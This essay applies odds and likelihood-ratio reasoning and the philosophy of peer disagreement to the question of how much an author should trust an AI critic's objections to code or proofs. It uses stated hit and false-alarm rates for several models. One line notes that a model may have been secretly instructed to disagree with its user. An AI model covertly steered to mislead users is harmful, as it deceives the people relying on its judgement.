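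Testing the critic on ten sound pieces is a good start, because that is enough to reveal whether it objects to everything. If it objects to all ten, its false alarm rate is very probably above 74%. Its hit rate can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is at most about 1.35, and no objection from this critic should raise a 20% estimate above about 25%.

Suppose instead that an author tries GPT-5.4 on ten flawed and ten sound pieces, and it objects to 8 and 5 of them. The ratio is 1.6, which raises the estimate from 20% to 29%. But with only twenty cases, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so the right answer could be anywhere from 17% to 44%. One compromise is to count the published rates as if they were ten more cases of each kind. GPT-5.4 objected to 96.5% of the buggy modules and 28.9% of the correct ones, which brings the totals to about 17.6 objections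 to 20 flawed pieces and 7.9 objections to 20 sound ones. The ratio is then 2.2, which raises the estimate to 36%. An author whose work is very unlike short hardware modules should give the published rates less weight than ten cases.

If the critic makes a specific objection to a "sound" piece, the author should check it before recording a false alarm.

### Counting a reason only once

The likelihood ratio of an objection applies to someone who knows only that the model objected. Once the author has fully checked the model's reason, the result of that check replaces the ratio.

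In Mahmud's audit of explanations, GPT-4.1 gave a false reason for 9 of the 112 buggy modules it caught. It also rejected 67 correct modules, and its reasons for those must have been false if the answer key is right. Suppose an author starts with a 20% estimate that a module is wrong, gets an objection from GPT-4.1, and can check any reason perfectly. If GPT-4.1 has found a real bug, the estimate rises to 100%. If its reason is false, the ratio is 9 ÷ 67, or 0.13, and the estimate falls to 3%.

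The original figure of 30% is the weighted average of these two outcomes. About 27% of the objections this author receives will name a real bug, and the other 73% will not (0.27 × 100% + 0.73 × 3% ≈ 30%). An author who has found the model's reason to be false shouldn't raise the estimate above 3% because the model objected, since the 3% already takes the objection into account.

The mistake would be worse with a better critic. All 110 of Claude Haiku 5.5's correct objections had accurate reasons, so when one of its reasons turns out to be false, the module is probably sound. Someone who found the reason false and still multiplied the odds by 55 would be relying on a record that the model built by giving true reasons.

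The critic's track record still counts if a proof is too long to check in full or the author might misread it, as with the geologist in *Argument Screens Off Authority*.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued that when two people share the same evidence, one person's belief only reflects that evidence, so counting the belief as well would count the evidence twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common reply. If a forensic expert has studied the evidence and thinks the defendant is guilty, that is a further reason to think so, even for someone who has seen the same evidence. Kelly later accepted in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that other people's opinions usually matter, because anyone can misjudge what their evidence shows.

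The two positions are compatible. Another opinion about the evidence is useful to the extent that the person weighing it may have misread that evidence. If the author runs the failing input and sees the module fail, a misreading is very unlikely, so the critic's opinion adds almost nothing.

### Disagreement between equals

How much should a disagreement count when you can't fully check the reason for it? Philosophers have mostly studied this question for *epistemic peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about the matter in dispute.

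Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that peers should give each other's conclusions equal weight. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a series of horse races and disagree about who won some of them. Nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own answer whenever you disagreed, you could conclude after enough races that you were the better judge, just by assuming that your friend had made most of the mistakes. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident each time.

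The general rule also covers people who aren't peers. When someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement like this one. That probability can take the circumstances into account. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and it is hot, you should favor your own answer. If you calculate that a share of a modest dinner bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you can also favor your own answer, because answers that strike you as crazy have usually been wrong.

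By this standard, whether a critic is an author's peer or superior depends partly on how likely the author was to be wrong before the objection. For the author who starts with a 20% chance of being wrong, GPT-5.4 is nearly a peer, because the author is right 55% of the time after it objects. Claude Haiku 5.5 is far superior to this author, and GPT-4.1 is inferior. For the expert who starts with a 2% chance, Claude Haiku 5.5 is roughly a peer.

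Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, bases a similar view on a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, you can't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion when you decide how much weight someone else's opinion on the same question deserves. This rules out arguing, "My module is correct, so a model that disagrees must be unreliable." Without it, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts this way.

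Independence does allow you to use facts about how you reasoned. In one of Christensen's examples, you and a friend each work out in your heads what each person owes on a bill, and you get $43 and your friend gets $45. You have equally good records, so you should both become much less confident. In another, you work it out on paper and with a calculator, check it several times and get $43 each time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful but announces $45. You can remain confident, because two people who are that careful almost never disagree. One of you must be joking, drunk or lying, and you can rule these out for yourself more easily than for your friend. You could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so your reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

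Users have a similar advantage over a model. They know that nobody has secretly instructed them to disagree, but they can't rule out that someone has instructed the model to.

In the odds calculation, Independence applies most directly to the likelihood ratio, which should come from the critic's record on other work. Elga's rule also affects the starting estimate. Suppose an author's argument looks airtight and they feel only a 2% doubt, but 20% of their airtight arguments have failed in the past. On Elga's view, they should start from 20%, because they would have given that figure before working through this argument. An objection from Claude Haiku 5.5 then raises their doubt to 93%, whereas the same objection would raise it to only 53% if they started from 2%.

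### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence justifies only 20% confidence in a hypothesis. You read it correctly and are 20% confident, while I misread it and am 80% confident. If we split the difference, we both end up at 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. In a worse case, the evidence justifies 30% confidence, but two people misread it and are 70% and 90% confident. They average their views to 80%, which now seems justified, although neither was justified in being that confident before they met.

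Christensen replies that the equal weight view only describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. People who misread the rest of their evidence can respond to the disagreement correctly and still have an unreasonable belief. So the view doesn't imply that the two people who settle on 80% are justified.

Kelly himself holds the total evidence view, in which both the original evidence and other people's opinions count, and their relative weight depends on the case. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, who each say it is invalid. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong. But a valid proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel it.

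This seems right in hindsight, but it is harder to apply during a disagreement, because an author with an invalid proof may feel just as certain as one with a valid proof. Kelly accepts that people can't always tell whether they have reasoned well, which is why he thinks disagreement should matter. An author who appeals to the strength of the original evidence therefore needs to examine it again, by simulating the module or rereading the proof line by line, because remembering how convincing the evidence seemed adds nothing new.

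*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (Wilson, 2010) shows that the equal weight view also has a technical problem, because the result can depend on whether you learn about a disagreement before or after other evidence. Simple averaging is an example. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a bug, a peer thinks 80%, and a test that the peer hasn't seen multiplies the odds of a bug by 4. If you average first, you get 50%, and the test raises it to 80%. If you see the test first, it raises your 20% to 50%, and averaging with the peer gives 65%. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence gives the same result in any order, as long as the ratios allow for any overlap between the pieces. This is another reason not to average your estimate with a model's stated probability.

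Philosophers still dispute whether peers who disagree should move toward each other. *From Independence to Conciliationism* calls itself an obituary for the view that they should, but Justin (2025) defends that view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

### A critic of unknown reliability

Often the user doesn't know whether a model is a peer. Elga explains how to use a rating of an advisor, but not how to arrive at one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if you have no reason to think either side is better placed to judge, you should respond as you would to a peer. The user and the model are unlikely to be exactly equally reliable, but a user who can't tell which is more reliable can do no better than treat them as equals.

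Christensen's approach fits language models better. He compares two rules. Under the first, you move toward the other party unless you have independent reason to think that you are more likely to be right. If someone disputed nearly everything you believe, you would have no independent reasons left and would have to give up most of your beliefs. Christensen's example is a man in a foil hat who says that almost everyone else is deluded. Under the second rule, which he prefers, you move only as far as you have good independent reason to think the other party is reliable. An unfamiliar chatbot could make you doubt almost anything under the first rule, but under the second you wouldn't change your mind until you had such a reason to trust it.

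Kelly reaches a similar answer by arguing that a person's belief is evidence in the same way as litmus paper turning red, because it correlates with the truth. A machine that predicts rain correctly 70% of the time should count as much as a forecaster who does equally well. So the weight of a model's objection depends on how often its objections are right, whether or not the model really believes them. A user who has no idea how often that is should rely mostly on the original evidence.

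The odds calculation can supply a number, which none of these views does. Suppose a product doesn't disclose its model, and the user thinks the model is equally likely to behave like GPT-4.1 or like Claude Haiku 5.5. Averaging the two models' rates gives a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so an objection has a ratio of 3.2 and raises a 20% estimate to 45%. The two models would separately give 30% and 93%, so 45% is well below their midpoint of 61%. The objection also raises the chance that the model behaves like GPT-4.1 from 50% to 76%, because GPT-4.1 objects much more often.

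Repeated disagreement can be even more informative about the critic's reliability. Christensen imagines someone who owns an almanac that is 98% accurate. Of the other almanacs, 99% are just as accurate and 1% are nearly always wrong. If a stranger's almanac contradicts the owner's on one yes-or-no fact, the chance that the owner's is right falls from 98% to about 60%. If it contradicts the owner's on 17 facts in a row, the owner should go back to trusting their own almanac on all 17, because two good almanacs would almost never disagree so often. This works only if the owner is already very sure that their almanac isn't one of the bad ones. A user whom a model contradicts on 17 unrelated points also needs to be very sure that they aren't the unreliable one, and can check by looking up a few of the points.

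A user can also test the undisclosed model on a module they know is correct. If the model objects, there is a 97% chance it behaves like GPT-4.1, and its next objection should raise a 20% estimate only to 30%. If it approves, its next objection should raise the estimate to 57%.
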